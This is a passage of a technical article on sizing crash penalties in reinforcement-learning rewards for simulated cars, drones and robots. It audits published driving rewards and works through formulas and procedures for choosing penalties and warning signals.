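| Roach | 22 | 77% | 2.42 | 0.45 |
| Think2Drive | 7 | 39% | 2.55 | 0.97 |

CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did, and almost never hit a pedestrian. It collided with vehicles twice as often as PDM-Lite, but PDM-Lite has the unfair advantage of being given advance information about which hazard is coming. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4 km/h. Some of CaRL's collisions were arguably not its fault, because CARLA counts a collision against a car even when it is hit from behind.

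Only part of this is due to the reward. Jaeger and colleagues trained the same kind of planner with Roach's reward and with their own, and varied how much experience they used for each policy update. With little experience per update, Roach's reward gave a driving score of 34 and theirs gave 21. With four times as much, the scores were 2 and 38. At their best settings, the two rewards therefore scored 34 and 38, a modest difference given the variation between training runs. The larger gain came from increasing the training data from 10 million to 300 million steps, with much more experience per update, which raised the score from 31 to 64. Their simple reward mattered mainly because it still worked with the large updates that this scaling required.

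The score of 2 is an example of a car learning not to move, though not because of a heavy collision penalty. Roach's reward function gives the car reward on every step for being in the right position and pointing the right way, and a stationary car can do both. With large updates, training got stuck on policies that did not drive at all on many routes. The same reward taught some cars to wait at green lights. Jaeger and colleagues also describe an earlier reward made up only of penalties for colliding and leaving the road. If other traffic reacts to the car, never moving is the best possible policy under that reward. Cars trained with it learned to drive partly because they were also imitating human drivers.

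An agent may stay put because the reward favours standing still, because it gains no reward for moving, or because it is so unskilled that the crash penalty outweighs what it gains by moving. Only the last reason supports using a small penalty. Jaeger and colleagues do not report training with a larger T, so their results show that a small penalty can work but not that a large one would have failed.

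### Putting CaRL through the tests

Jaeger and colleagues cite the survey by Knox and colleagues but do not apply its tests to their own reward. The figures below are new calculations from their published formula, not results from their paper.

A car that drives perfectly for half the route and then crashes collects 50 and loses 1, for a return of 49. A car that never moves collects nothing, and its episode ends after 90 seconds without a deduction, for a return of 0. CaRL's reward therefore fails the first test by a wide margin, and T would have to exceed 50 for it to pass. The second test has no answer, because even a car that crashed halfway on every trip would rank above a parked one.

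CaRL's reward can fail the test by Knox and colleagues even though the system has so few collisions, because the test compares two bad trips. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that the policy that maximises it also maximises the benchmark's driving score. A complete route without infractions earns 100, and nothing can earn more. The reward puts the perfect trip first but gets the order of the imperfect ones wrong, just as the driving example from Muslimani and colleagues did with a crash return of −50.

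The wrong order matters here because CaRL was well short of perfect, completing 82% of its routes on average. For example, one imperfect car might always cover 80% of the route and then stop safely, for a return of 80. Another might finish nine trips in ten and crash halfway through the tenth, for an expected return of 94.9. The second car earns the higher return, though a passenger might well prefer the first. An algorithm choosing between two such policies would move towards the one that crashes.

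Discounting makes the reward more tolerant of risk than its undiscounted totals suggest. Jaeger and colleagues trained with gamma at 0.99 and ten steps a second. On a 1 km route at CaRL's average speed, the discounted value of all future driving is about 4.6 points. An agent that collides therefore loses around 4.5 points of future progress plus the penalty of 1. The penalty is small compared with the 100 undiscounted points for the route, but it is nearly a fifth of what the agent loses by crashing during training.

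With the same numbers, suppose the car can either wait five seconds for a gap in traffic or pull out at once and risk a collision. Waiting reduces the discounted value of the rest of the trip from about 4.6 to 2.8, so pulling out scores higher as long as the chance of a crash is below roughly 32%. Without discounting, waiting would not lower the total, so no crash risk would be worth taking. Jaeger and colleagues say they left speed out of the reward because the discount factor already creates urgency.

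There is little sign that the trained car took such gambles in CARLA. The two common failures that Jaeger and colleagues describe there are missing motorway exits and being hit by cars that run red lights. They did see similar behaviour in a second simulator, nuPlan, where the planners drove aggressively for quick progress and put less weight on avoiding collisions. Scenes in nuPlan last only 15 seconds, and a car that finishes its route early has no further reward to lose.

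Their remedy was a survival bonus. In the nuPlan version, 60 of the 100 available points come from lasting the full 15 seconds and 40 from progress. Staying still for the whole scene now returns 60 and crashing halfway returns 49.6, so this version passes the first test, but only because the test puts the crash at the midpoint. A car that crashes any time after about 60% of the scene still scores higher than one that stays still. On the second test, a policy that succeeds about once for every four crashes scores the same on average as staying still.

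### Raising the penalty during training

A fixed crash penalty small enough not to deter an unskilled policy from driving will be too small once the policy drives competently. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues propose first deciding what level of risk is acceptable on a real road and setting the true penalty accordingly. Training then starts with a much smaller penalty and raises it in stages to the true value, so the finished policy is trained on the proper reward.

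A simple version of CaRL's reward shows how much room such a schedule has. Let a full route earn 100 and let every failed trip end in a crash halfway. If the car finishes a share q of its trips, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the crash penalty is below

50 + 100q / (1 − q).

| Share of trips completed | Largest penalty at which driving still beats parking |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61 |
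| 50% | 150 |
| 90% | 950 |
| 99% | 9,950 |

A penalty of 900 would stop a beginner from driving at all, but a car that finishes nine trips in ten would still drive. The first row shows that even a driver that fails nine times in ten would still drive with a penalty of 60, which is enough to pass the first test. Beginners that crash within metres of the start would not, and those are the drivers Jaeger and colleagues had in mind in CaRL.

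If the schedule raises the penalty faster than the policy improves, the car may stop moving and stop learning. Another option, which Knox and colleagues suggest, is to start from a policy that already drives passably. They argue for both the schedule and this option but test neither, and they list a demonstration as future work. If the car still does not drive once the penalty has reached its true value, staying parked may be the right behaviour because the policy is not yet safe enough to drive.

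In *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and Yu (2022) set the collision penalty at 20 or half of the reward earned so far in the episode, whichever is smaller. A car that crashes immediately therefore loses nothing, and no collision can push its return below zero, which is what a car that never moves receives. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the cap. It would keep an untrained policy driving, but it stays in place throughout training, so the reward always ranks a crash after some progress above staying parked.

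### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey for rewards from 2025 and 2026. Abouelazm and colleagues called for a framework to validate driving rewards in 2024, which suggests that the tests were not yet routine. Several recent papers print enough of their reward for a rough audit. The results below are again new calculations, and the few papers they cover are not a representative sample.

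Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, deduct 500 for a collision, which ends the episode, and add 200 for reaching the goal. At each 0.05-second step, they also deduct 1 for every m/s by which the car misses its target speed of 5 m/s, and another 2 if it is barely moving. A stationary car loses 7 per step, so after 3.6 seconds it has lost as much as it would in a collision.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a much simpler reward: 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints. Their collision penalty grows with speed and with a weight drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated driver. The table uses a speed of 50 km/h and the maximum weight of 1, which they also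 used for evaluation. It omits their small rewards for good lane position and steady movement.

| Reward | Crash | Stay put | Success | Successful trips per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, CARLA version | 49 | 0 | 100 | None: crash preferred |
| CaRL, nuPlan version | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | 0.26 |
| Khanzada and Kwon | No worse than −500 | About −1,450 | At least 200 | None: crash preferred |
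| *Building reliable sim driving agents* | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sisask and colleagues | −1.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |

Three of the five pass the first test, compared with two of nine, but with so few examples the difference means little. None of them requires one successful trip per crash. Trips differ in length, so the last column does not rank the rewards by strictness. For Sisask and colleagues, 0.69 trips per crash is about 0.66 km per collision, compared with an estimate of roughly 2,000 km for the drunk teenager.

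Khanzada and Kwon trained their cars without other traffic, so the cars never had a good reason to stand still. In traffic, the same penalties could produce the behaviour that Abouelazm and colleagues warn of, where a car stuck behind an obstacle scores higher by driving into it than by waiting. *Building reliable sim driving agents* passes on the assumption that a crash stops the car from reaching its goal. In that simulator, the car may carry on after a collision. If it then reaches its goal, it gets 0.25 in total, which is more than a parked car gets. Sisask and colleagues vary the collision weight to fill their simulated city with different kinds of driver. Some of these drivers are meant to largely ignore collisions, so their rewards fail the test by design.

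Two further papers from 2025 can be checked only in part, because their step-by-step reward terms could change the ranking. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) deducts 50 for a collision and gives 100 for reaching the goal. Taken alone, these terms balance at two crashes per success. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, a car that arrived on four trips in ten and hit a pedestrian on the other six would rank above one that never set off. A method that limits risk by other means need not rely on such terms, but they value a pedestrian's safety far less than people ordinarily do.

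CaRL fails the first test largely because a car keeps the progress it made before the crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) removes that progress by scoring driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and replacing the return for the whole stretch with −5 if there is a collision anywhere in it. Within a stretch, a crash therefore ranks below standing still on a clear road. The penalty is still small on the second test. If full progress earns 1 per step, a clean stretch returns about 27.5, so a policy that crashed five times for each clean run would still have a positive average return, counting only that stretch.

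## Setting the size of a crash penalty

Most of the driving rewards that failed the tests did include a crash penalty, but one too small to matter. For the inspection drone, the right size follows from the equation that gave the value of flying close to the line. Let C be a penalty that the drone pays once, on the step when it crashes. Each step near the wire then earns r_near minus an expected penalty of pC, so the value of staying close becomes

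V = (r_near − pC) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The cautious policy never pays the penalty, so its value is still r_far / (1 − γ). It ranks higher when

C > (r_near − r_far) / p − γ r_far / (1 − γ).

The subtracted term, 99, is the implicit crash cost, which is the future reward lost in a crash. The term before it is the bonus for one close step divided by the crash probability, p. A drone near the wire lasts 1/p steps on average if no time limit intervenes, so this term is the total bonus it can expect to collect before it crashes. At the windy site, the drone lasts 500 steps on average and collects 0.5 per step, for a total of 250. The lost future reward offsets 99 of this, so the penalty has to exceed 151. At the calm site, the drone lasts 10,000 steps on average and collects a bonus of 5,000, so the penalty has to exceed 4,901.

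Rarer crashes therefore need larger penalties. If an engineer raises the penalty at the windy site until the drone backs away from the wire, and then sends the same drone to the calm site, it may well hover by the wire again.

The formula also works in reverse. For a given penalty, staying close ranks first at any crash rate below 0.5 / (C + 99).

| Crash penalty | Break-even crash rate per step | Chance of a crash in 1,000 close steps at that rate |
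|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 0.459% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.251% | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.045% | 36.6% |
| 9,901 | 0.005% | 4.9% |

A reward function that gives 1 per step and subtracts 100 for a crash can still favour a policy that crashes on nine flights out of ten.

No finite penalty keeps the drone away from the wire at every site, because the threshold grows without limit as p approaches zero. Whether this is a defect depends on what the operator wants. Suppose the operator considers a crash as bad as losing 10,000 steps of safe inspection. A penalty of 9,901, plus the implicit 99, matches that valuation and ranks the cautious policy first at both sites. At a third site, with a crash rate of only 0.001% per step, the drone would hover close to the wire. By the operator's own valuation it should, since each close step gains 0.5 and has an expected crash loss of 0.1. Basing the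 penalty on how bad the operator considers a crash also means that nobody needs to know p in advance.

Other design choices also change the threshold. With gamma at 0.999, the implicit penalty for crashing rises to 999, so the windy site needs no added penalty and the calm site needs about 4,001. Subtracting 6 from the reward on every step, as in the earlier example, raises the thresholds to 745 and 5,495. If the time limit counts as a real end, the penalty must cover the whole bonus, 250 or 5,000, to keep the drone away from the wire through the last step.

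### Crashes that become unavoidable in advance

The drone crashes because of a random gust. In other tasks, the agent makes its mistake some time before the crash. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is approaching too fast to stop in time. A state like this, from which every course of action leads to a crash, is irrecoverable.

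Irrecoverable states weaken a crash penalty because the crash comes some steps after the mistake. During that delay, the agent can keep collecting reward, and the discount factor gamma reduces the penalty's weight. Thomas and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be to offset both effects. They assume that the environment is deterministic, that every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that an agent in an irrecoverable state crashes within H steps whatever it does. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it takes to brake to a standstill.

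Instead of a single payment, they charge the agent an amount c on every step for ever after the crash. At the moment of the crash, this is equivalent to one payment of c / (1 − γ). An agent that makes the fatal mistake can do no better than collect r_max for H steps and then pay c for ever, which returns

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − cγ^H) / (1 − γ).

An agent that avoids irrecoverable states can do no worse than r_min on every step, which returns r_min / (1 − γ). The worst safe return exceeds the best unsafe one when

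c > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and gamma at 0.99, a delay of 10 steps requires a penalty of about 0.106 per step, or a single penalty of 10.6. A delay of 100 steps requires about 1.73 per step, or a single penalty of 173. If the lowest ordinary reward is −1 instead of 0, the single penalty for a delay of 10 steps rises from 10.6 to about 121, because a safe policy might then receive −1 at every step forever. These penalties are sufficient but often larger than necessary, since few tasks involve a choice between the best possible unsafe behaviour and the worst possible safe behaviour.

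When r_min exceeds r_max(1 − γ^H), the right-hand side of the condition is negative, and termination alone is enough to make crashing the worse option. The drone's ten-step dash between the wires satisfies this inequality until the reward for dashing reaches about 10.5 per step, the same break-even point as before.

The same formula is misleading for flying close to the wire. With rewards of 1 and 1.5, the condition holds for any delay up to 109 steps, so the drone would seem to need no penalty. The direct calculation gave a penalty of 151 at the windy site and 4,901 at the calm one. The results differ because Thomas and colleagues compare certain safety with a certain crash within H steps. A drone that has spent a step near the wire without meeting a gust can still back away, so it is not in an irrecoverable state, and the lemma does not apply to the small risk it took.

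In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments. They call an action irrecoverable if the agent will crash with probability at least θ, even if it follows the best possible policy afterwards. They assume that such an action leads to a crash within H steps with probability at least q. To find the penalty, they divide an inequality by qγ^H − θ. But they also note that q cannot exceed θ, which makes this quantity negative. Dividing by it therefore reverses the inequality, and no positive penalty satisfies the result.

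No penalty can reliably separate two actions whose risks lie just below and just above θ, because they may differ a great deal in reward but hardly at all in expected penalty. Correcting the algebra would therefore not be enough. The method works if there is a wide gap in risk between safe and unsafe actions. Suppose that after any safe action the agent can keep its risk of ever crashing below 1%, and that every other action leads to a crash within ten steps at least 90% of the time. For rewards between 0 and 1, a single penalty of about 23 is then enough. The drone has no such gap, because one close step adds very little risk.

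### Testing the derived penalty

Thomas and colleagues built their penalty into an algorithm called SMBPO. The algorithm learns a model of the environment from experience, uses it to predict ten steps ahead, and penalises the agent for predicted crashes as well as real ones. It recalculates the penalty during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, so nobody has to choose a value by hand.

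They tested the algorithm with the crash penalty on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. An episode ended when the robot fell or, for the cheetah, when its head touched the ground. They removed the survival bonuses that some of these tasks normally include, which left a reward for moving forward, reduced slightly for effort. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm without the penalty, both with and without the survival bonus, and four other safety methods that do not learn a model. They trained each method five times on each task.

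With the derived penalty, the robots earned at least as much reward as they did under the four other methods, with a fraction of the safety violations. The version with no penalty learned about as efficiently but had more violations. It is the fairest comparison because the four other methods lack the model as well as the penalty, and a model alone can speed up learning a great deal. Thomas and colleagues plot the results for the survival bonus but draw no separate conclusion about it.

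The experiments support using the penalty in practice more than they support the theorem behind it. The theorem guarantees safety with an imperfect model only if the agent assumes the worst outcome the model allows. Thomas and colleagues found that this made the agent too cautious to explore, so they tested a version that averages over the model's predictions instead. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts their derivation to agents that learn only from recorded data, using it to set how much to lower the estimated value of unsafe actions.

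### Why a large enough penalty exists

Thomas and colleagues' bound covers the worst case for a given range of rewards. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result. The "viability kernel" is the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. Every state outside it is either a failure or irrecoverable. The paper again assumes that nothing is random and that failure follows within some maximum time T once the agent leaves the kernel.

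Under these assumptions there is a finite threshold. With any penalty above it, an optimal policy that starts inside the kernel never fails, and it also earns as much as any safe policy can. The penalty does not distort the task, because a policy that never fails never pays it, however large it is. When time runs in steps, a sufficient threshold is

C* = (R_out (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + d / γ − V_low) / γ^T.

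Here R_out is the highest reward available outside the kernel, and V_low is the lowest value of any state inside it, assuming the agent behaves as well as it safely can. The difference d is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel minus the lowest reward for a step that ends inside. The large bracket is therefore an upper bound on what the agent could gain by failing, and dividing by γ^T compensates for the discounting of a penalty that arrives late.

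That division makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure. With gamma at 0.99, it multiplies the bracket by 1.1 for a delay of 10 steps, by 2.7 for 100 steps and by about 150 for 500 steps. With gamma at 0.9, a delay of 100 steps multiplies it by about 38,000. An agent with a low gamma may therefore need a very large penalty if it can prevent a crash only by acting many steps earlier.

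Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the safe far end, and if it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls. (Nobody would write this reward on purpose, but it makes the trade-off easy to calculate.) Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time. If the robot's horizon, the time over which the weight of a reward falls to about 37%, is 1 unit, their formula gives these thresholds:

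| Duration of the fall | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 5 | 295 |

For a fall lasting 1 unit, shortening the horizon to 0.2 raises the threshold from 4.4 to 59. Lengthening the horizon lowers the threshold only up to a point. At a horizon of 100 the threshold is 5.9, because a far-sighted robot also counts everything it loses by crossing the shelf.

Their other example is a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.6. If the satellite earns reward only for resting at its target height, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 per step for being near that height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect reward as it passes through at high speed on its way to failure. A reward that instead subtracts 1 per step for high speed, and a further amount for using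 the thruster, needs a penalty of 136, because it gives negative reward in some safe states. Before raising a penalty into the hundreds, it is worth checking whether the ordinary reward is positive in states where the agent can no longer avoid failure, or negative in states where it is safe.

The theorem does not cover random environments. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to those where the agent can guarantee its safety under any disturbance, as the drone can by keeping its distance. But the drone's threshold also depends on the probability of a gust, so any extension would have to account for that as well as the time to failure. If no policy is completely safe, they expect penalising failure to make the resulting policy worse.

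In practice, a neural network often estimates the values, and lowering its estimate for an unsafe state can also lower it for safe states nearby. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still works in that case. Many algorithms, including the one SMBPO builds on, also reward the agent for keeping its actions random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee for such agents, in which a large enough penalty makes the policy safe to within any tolerance above zero, but not perfectly safe.

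### A penalty for any task reward

A designer may want a crash penalty that still works if the other rewards change later. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, call the smallest such penalty the Minmax penalty. With it, the optimal policy has the lowest possible chance of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are within a known range. This definition of safety applies even where no policy can remove the risk entirely.

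Nangue Tasse and colleagues bound this penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest time the agent can be expected to take to reach the end of an episode. The controllability, K, is the smallest difference, other than zero, that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending in an unsafe state. A sufficient penalty is

(r_max − r_min) D / K.

A riskier policy can gain at most r_max − r_min in extra reward on each of D steps, and it raises the chance of a crash by at least K. Any penalty above the bound therefore lowers its expected return by more than the extra reward can raise it. The drone's formula also divides a bonus by a probability.

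The bound can be far too high. For the drone at the calm site, with flights of 1,000 steps and excluding the dash, it is about five million, but a penalty of 5,000 is enough. The bound is a thousand times larger because it combines the bonus for a whole flight near the wire with the risk from a single close step, and no policy can earn that whole bonus while taking only that risk.

Contrary to an early form of the theorem, a penalty below the bound can still produce a safe policy. Suppose the agent can go to a goal and earn 1 or step into a hazard and earn 0. The range of rewards is 1, the episode lasts one step and the choice changes the chance of disaster by 1, so the bound requires a penalty of 1. But the agent prefers the goal with no penalty at all. Even if the goal earned 0, the lowest reward in the range, any penalty above zero would be enough.

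The 2024 version no longer treats the bound as exact and instead places the Minmax penalty between a lower and an upper bound. It states that calculating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently for every environment. A penalty above the upper bound guarantees safety under the theorem's assumptions, while a smaller one may or may not work.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty in a small chain-walk environment, where the agent moves along a line of states. They measured how often the optimal policy failed and how long the agent took to learn it. Too small a penalty could lead to unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty could slow learning.

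They also tested a grid where the agent's moves sometimes slipped and a patch of lava lay between the agent and its goal. The agent learned either a short route or a longer, safer one, depending on how often it slipped. When it never slipped, a fairly small penalty was enough to make it avoid the lava consistently. When it slipped more often, the algorithm set a larger penalty, but the failure rate still rose because the agent started right next to the lava and sometimes slid in whatever it did.

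In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, the method produced safer policies than several established methods did, including some that cap harm. Their policies earned high returns but still collided often. The safer policies earned lower returns because the reward favoured heading straight for the goal.

In these experiments, the algorithm estimated the penalty from what it had learned so far. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) later made this rule its main contribution, though its abstract does not claim an exact bound. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty. The rule works with any learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

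The rule seems unlikely to work for rare crashes like the drone's. If the estimates at the calm site ranged from 0 to the true value of hovering close, the penalty would be about 150, well below the 4,901 needed for the drone. Extreme estimates early in training could raise the penalty, but not reliably. The rule looks better suited to tasks where a careless policy crashes often.

### What an oversized penalty costs

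In the theorem by Massiani and colleagues, a penalty can be a million times larger than necessary without doing harm, but only if the agent has a useful policy with no risk. Suppose instead that the drone also crashes with a small probability q per step when it keeps its distance, and that it can sit on its landing pad for a reward of 0. Flying then ranks above sitting only if C is less than 1/q. If q is 0.001%, a penalty above 100,000 would keep the drone on its pad.

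The penalty must be large enough to rank flying at a distance above flying close, but small enough to rank it above staying on the landing pad. A suitable penalty exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one. Flying close earns the drone 1.5 times as much as flying at a distance, so this condition holds if and only if flying close is more than 1.5 times as dangerous.

A correctly sized penalty can still be hard to learn from. If a crash at the calm site means a total loss of 10,000, each close step gains 0.5 and loses an expected 1, so backing away is correct. But nine close flights in ten finish without a crash, and in those the drone earns 50% more reward by flying near the wire and loses nothing. It would need about 16 crashes, or 160,000 close steps, before its average loss per close step exceeded the gain by two standard errors.

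A single crash can have the opposite effect. Many algorithms move an estimate a small part of the way towards each new observation. If the drone values cautious flight at 100 and then loses 9,901 in a freak accident, a 1% update takes the estimate down to about 0 in one step. The drone then has no reason to prefer flying to staying on the landing pad, and if it stays there, it will never correct the estimate.

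Thomas and colleagues saw a mild form of this trade-off when they fixed the penalty by hand. Larger penalties substantially reduced safety violations but slowed learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also report slower convergence with large penalties.

In other experiments, agents did not do the task at all. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty in a task where a robot has to press a button. One existing method then learned policies that never touched the button and earned returns close to zero. The paper's own method first searched for good movements and started learning from those, and all its policies still solved the task. Good policies therefore still existed under the large penalty, but an agent that learned from scratch failed to find them.

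Even a small penalty can cause this. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must follow a path to a goal and loses 1/128 for each step off the path. Episodes last up to 128 steps, so the penalties add up to at most 1. The agent can avoid ever stepping off the path, so the penalty does not change the best policy. Yet the success rate was 0 for every type of network in the study, because the agents learned to stay on squares they already knew to be safe until time ran out. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states brought the success rate back to between 0.55 and 0.60 for the two networks that had done about as well without the penalty. A matching penalty did not cause the same failure in a second task, because that task had no safe place to wait.

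The danger thus comes more from an agent finding a way to avoid the penalty before it finds any reward than from the penalty's size. Jaeger and colleagues kept CaRL's penalty small for this reason. Early experience can also have a lasting effect, and *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) links excessive caution to the heavy penalties that agents receive early in training. In its tests of a method that caps expected harm, tightening the cap reduced failures but made the agent more cautious, and at the tightest setting the agent did not move. Resetting part of what an agent has learned can make it less cautious, but in a related test this caused many more failures during training.

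The best penalty size also varies between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) trained a separate network to estimate penalties for unsafe actions and tried several weights for them. Every weight worked for a pendulum, but only the higher ones gave stable learning and fewer safety interventions for a quadrotor. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, a low weight worked best. As in the navigation task, the most rewarding place for the drone is also the dangerous one, so a weight copied from a task where safe behaviour also performs well may not suit it.

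Even when a higher crash penalty helps, its effects can vary between training runs. Hao raised the collision penalty for the simulated robot arm from 0.2 to 10 and trained it ten times. Collisions fell from 6.5% to 1.0% under the training conditions, and the arm's average clearance from the pillars rose to 17.3 mm. But only three of the ten trained arms kept more than 20 mm away, and only two succeeded safely more than half the time with the largest obstacles. An engineer who trained only one arm could easily have overestimated or underestimated the benefit of the higher penalty.

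Starting from a competent policy avoids some of these problems. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents given penalties of 1 or 1,000 for safety violations. Its quadrotor agents started from a policy already trained without penalties to follow a course, because they might otherwise have explored poorly. Without this step, the comparison would not have tested penalties fairly, and older comparisons that omit it may understate how well penalties can work.

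### Choosing a value

A penalty is easier to choose in units that people understand than as a bare number. For deterministic tasks that penalise each step, *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) expresses the penalty for entering a bad region as the number of extra steps an agent may take to avoid it. If the penalty per step is 0.1 and a detour of 50 extra steps is acceptable, the penalty for entering the region should be 5.

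Leahy and colleagues multiply the penalty by the same factor again for each more serious kind of failure, so that the agent always accepts a lesser harm to avoid a greater one. With a factor of 50, the next penalties are 250 and 12,500. Three levels already produce numbers that a learning algorithm may struggle with, which is a reason to keep the list of separate harms short.

For an agent that earns reward on ordinary steps, the following procedure gives a starting value.

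1. Ask how much ordinary reward the operator would give up to prevent one crash, and subtract the implicit crash cost. For the drone, this is 10,000 − 99 = 9,901.
2. Divide the extra reward for the risky behaviour by the total cost of a crash. The result for the drone is a break-even crash rate of 0.005% per step. Compare it with the crash rate at the calmest place where the agent will work, not the roughest. If the agent would still take a risk that the operator rejects, the operator has either put too low a price on a crash or wants a fixed limit on risk, which a penalty cannot reliably express.
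3. Estimate the longest delay between a fatal mistake and the crash. Put it into the formula by Thomas and colleagues, divide the result by 1 − γ to get a single payment, and use that figure if it is higher than the one from step 1. The drone's result is negative for any delay up to 109 steps, so 9,901 stands. If the formula gives a huge number, look first for ordinary rewards that pay the agent in irrecoverable states or charge it in safe ones.
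4. Check the ceiling. The safest useful policy, with whatever risk it carries, should still rank above doing nothing. If cautious flight has a crash rate of 0.001% per step, the ceiling is 100,000, about ten times the chosen penalty.
5. Train several agents at the chosen value and several more at about a third of it and three times it. Record crashes and completed work separately, because a motionless agent also has a perfect crash record.
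6. If the agents stand still at the chosen value but work at a lower one, start from the working policy and raise the penalty in stages. Leaving the penalty low would bring back the original fault.
7. Repeat the calculation whenever somebody changes gamma, the length of a step, the time limit or any other term in the reward.

Most of this can be unnecessary when the reward is only meant to teach safety. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a component whose only purpose is to keep an agent safe. The component earns 1 for each safe step and receives a penalty of 1 / (1 − γ) when it fails, which keeps every value estimate between −100 and 100 if gamma is 0.99. Dangerous steps earn no bonus that the penalty must outweigh, so the designers could choose a penalty size that makes learning stable.

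## Adding warnings before the crash

An agent that is penalised only for crashing has to crash to learn where the danger is. At the calm site, nine in ten of the inspection drone's close flights give no sign of risk. Abouelazm and colleagues make the same criticism of driving rewards that respond only to collisions, because a near miss then scores as well as careful driving.

An agent can also forget its crashes. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action from a store of past experience. Once the agent stops crashing, new experience replaces the old crashes in the store. The network's estimates for dangerous states then drift, and the agent crashes again. A bigger penalty does not prevent this, because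 it is deleted from the store along with the crash.

Designers therefore often add a signal that arrives before the crash. Some of these signals help the agent learn without changing how policies rank, while others change the ranking, for better or worse.

### Signals that come before a crash

The simplest warning signal is the distance to an obstacle. *From Seeing to Experiencing*, a 2025 paper on robot navigation, penalises the robot on every step it is near an obstacle and deducts 200 if it hits one. The per-step penalty is 0.001 divided by the distance to the obstacle's centre, capped at 0.02. Even at the cap, the robot would have to spend 10,000 steps beside an obstacle to lose as much as it does in one collision, so the penalty is more of a warning than a deterrent.

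Distance is a poor measure of danger unless it is combined with speed, since a car parked ten centimetres from another is safe. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones with a penalty for crashing and a proximity penalty that depends on speed. Changing the size of the proximity penalty gives them some control over the balance between winning and avoiding crashes. Their main result is a crash rate of 23%, against 78% for drones trained alone, but this compares training methods and does not isolate the effect of the proximity penalty.

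Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or lane. The reward in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) includes a penalty that starts when this time falls below a threshold and grows to 1 per step as the time approaches zero. A collision adds a further penalty of 50. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend this combination of a continuous warning and a separate collision penalty. They prefer time to collision over distance because a short time requires an immediate response, whereas a short distance may not.

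In CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues use the same quantity as a reward multiplier. The software projects every road user forward at constant speed, and if the car's outline would overlap another road user's, the car earns only half the usual reward for progress. In CARLA, the reduction lasts for the next 500 simulator steps. Like CaRL's other multipliers, this one cannot make driving worth less than standing still.

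### Shaping that cannot change the ranking

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any rough guess at how good the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

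Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what these extra rewards add up to over an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_N. After discounting, the first three are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀),
γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁),
γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on down the list. Only the two ends survive, and the whole episode's shaping comes to

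γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

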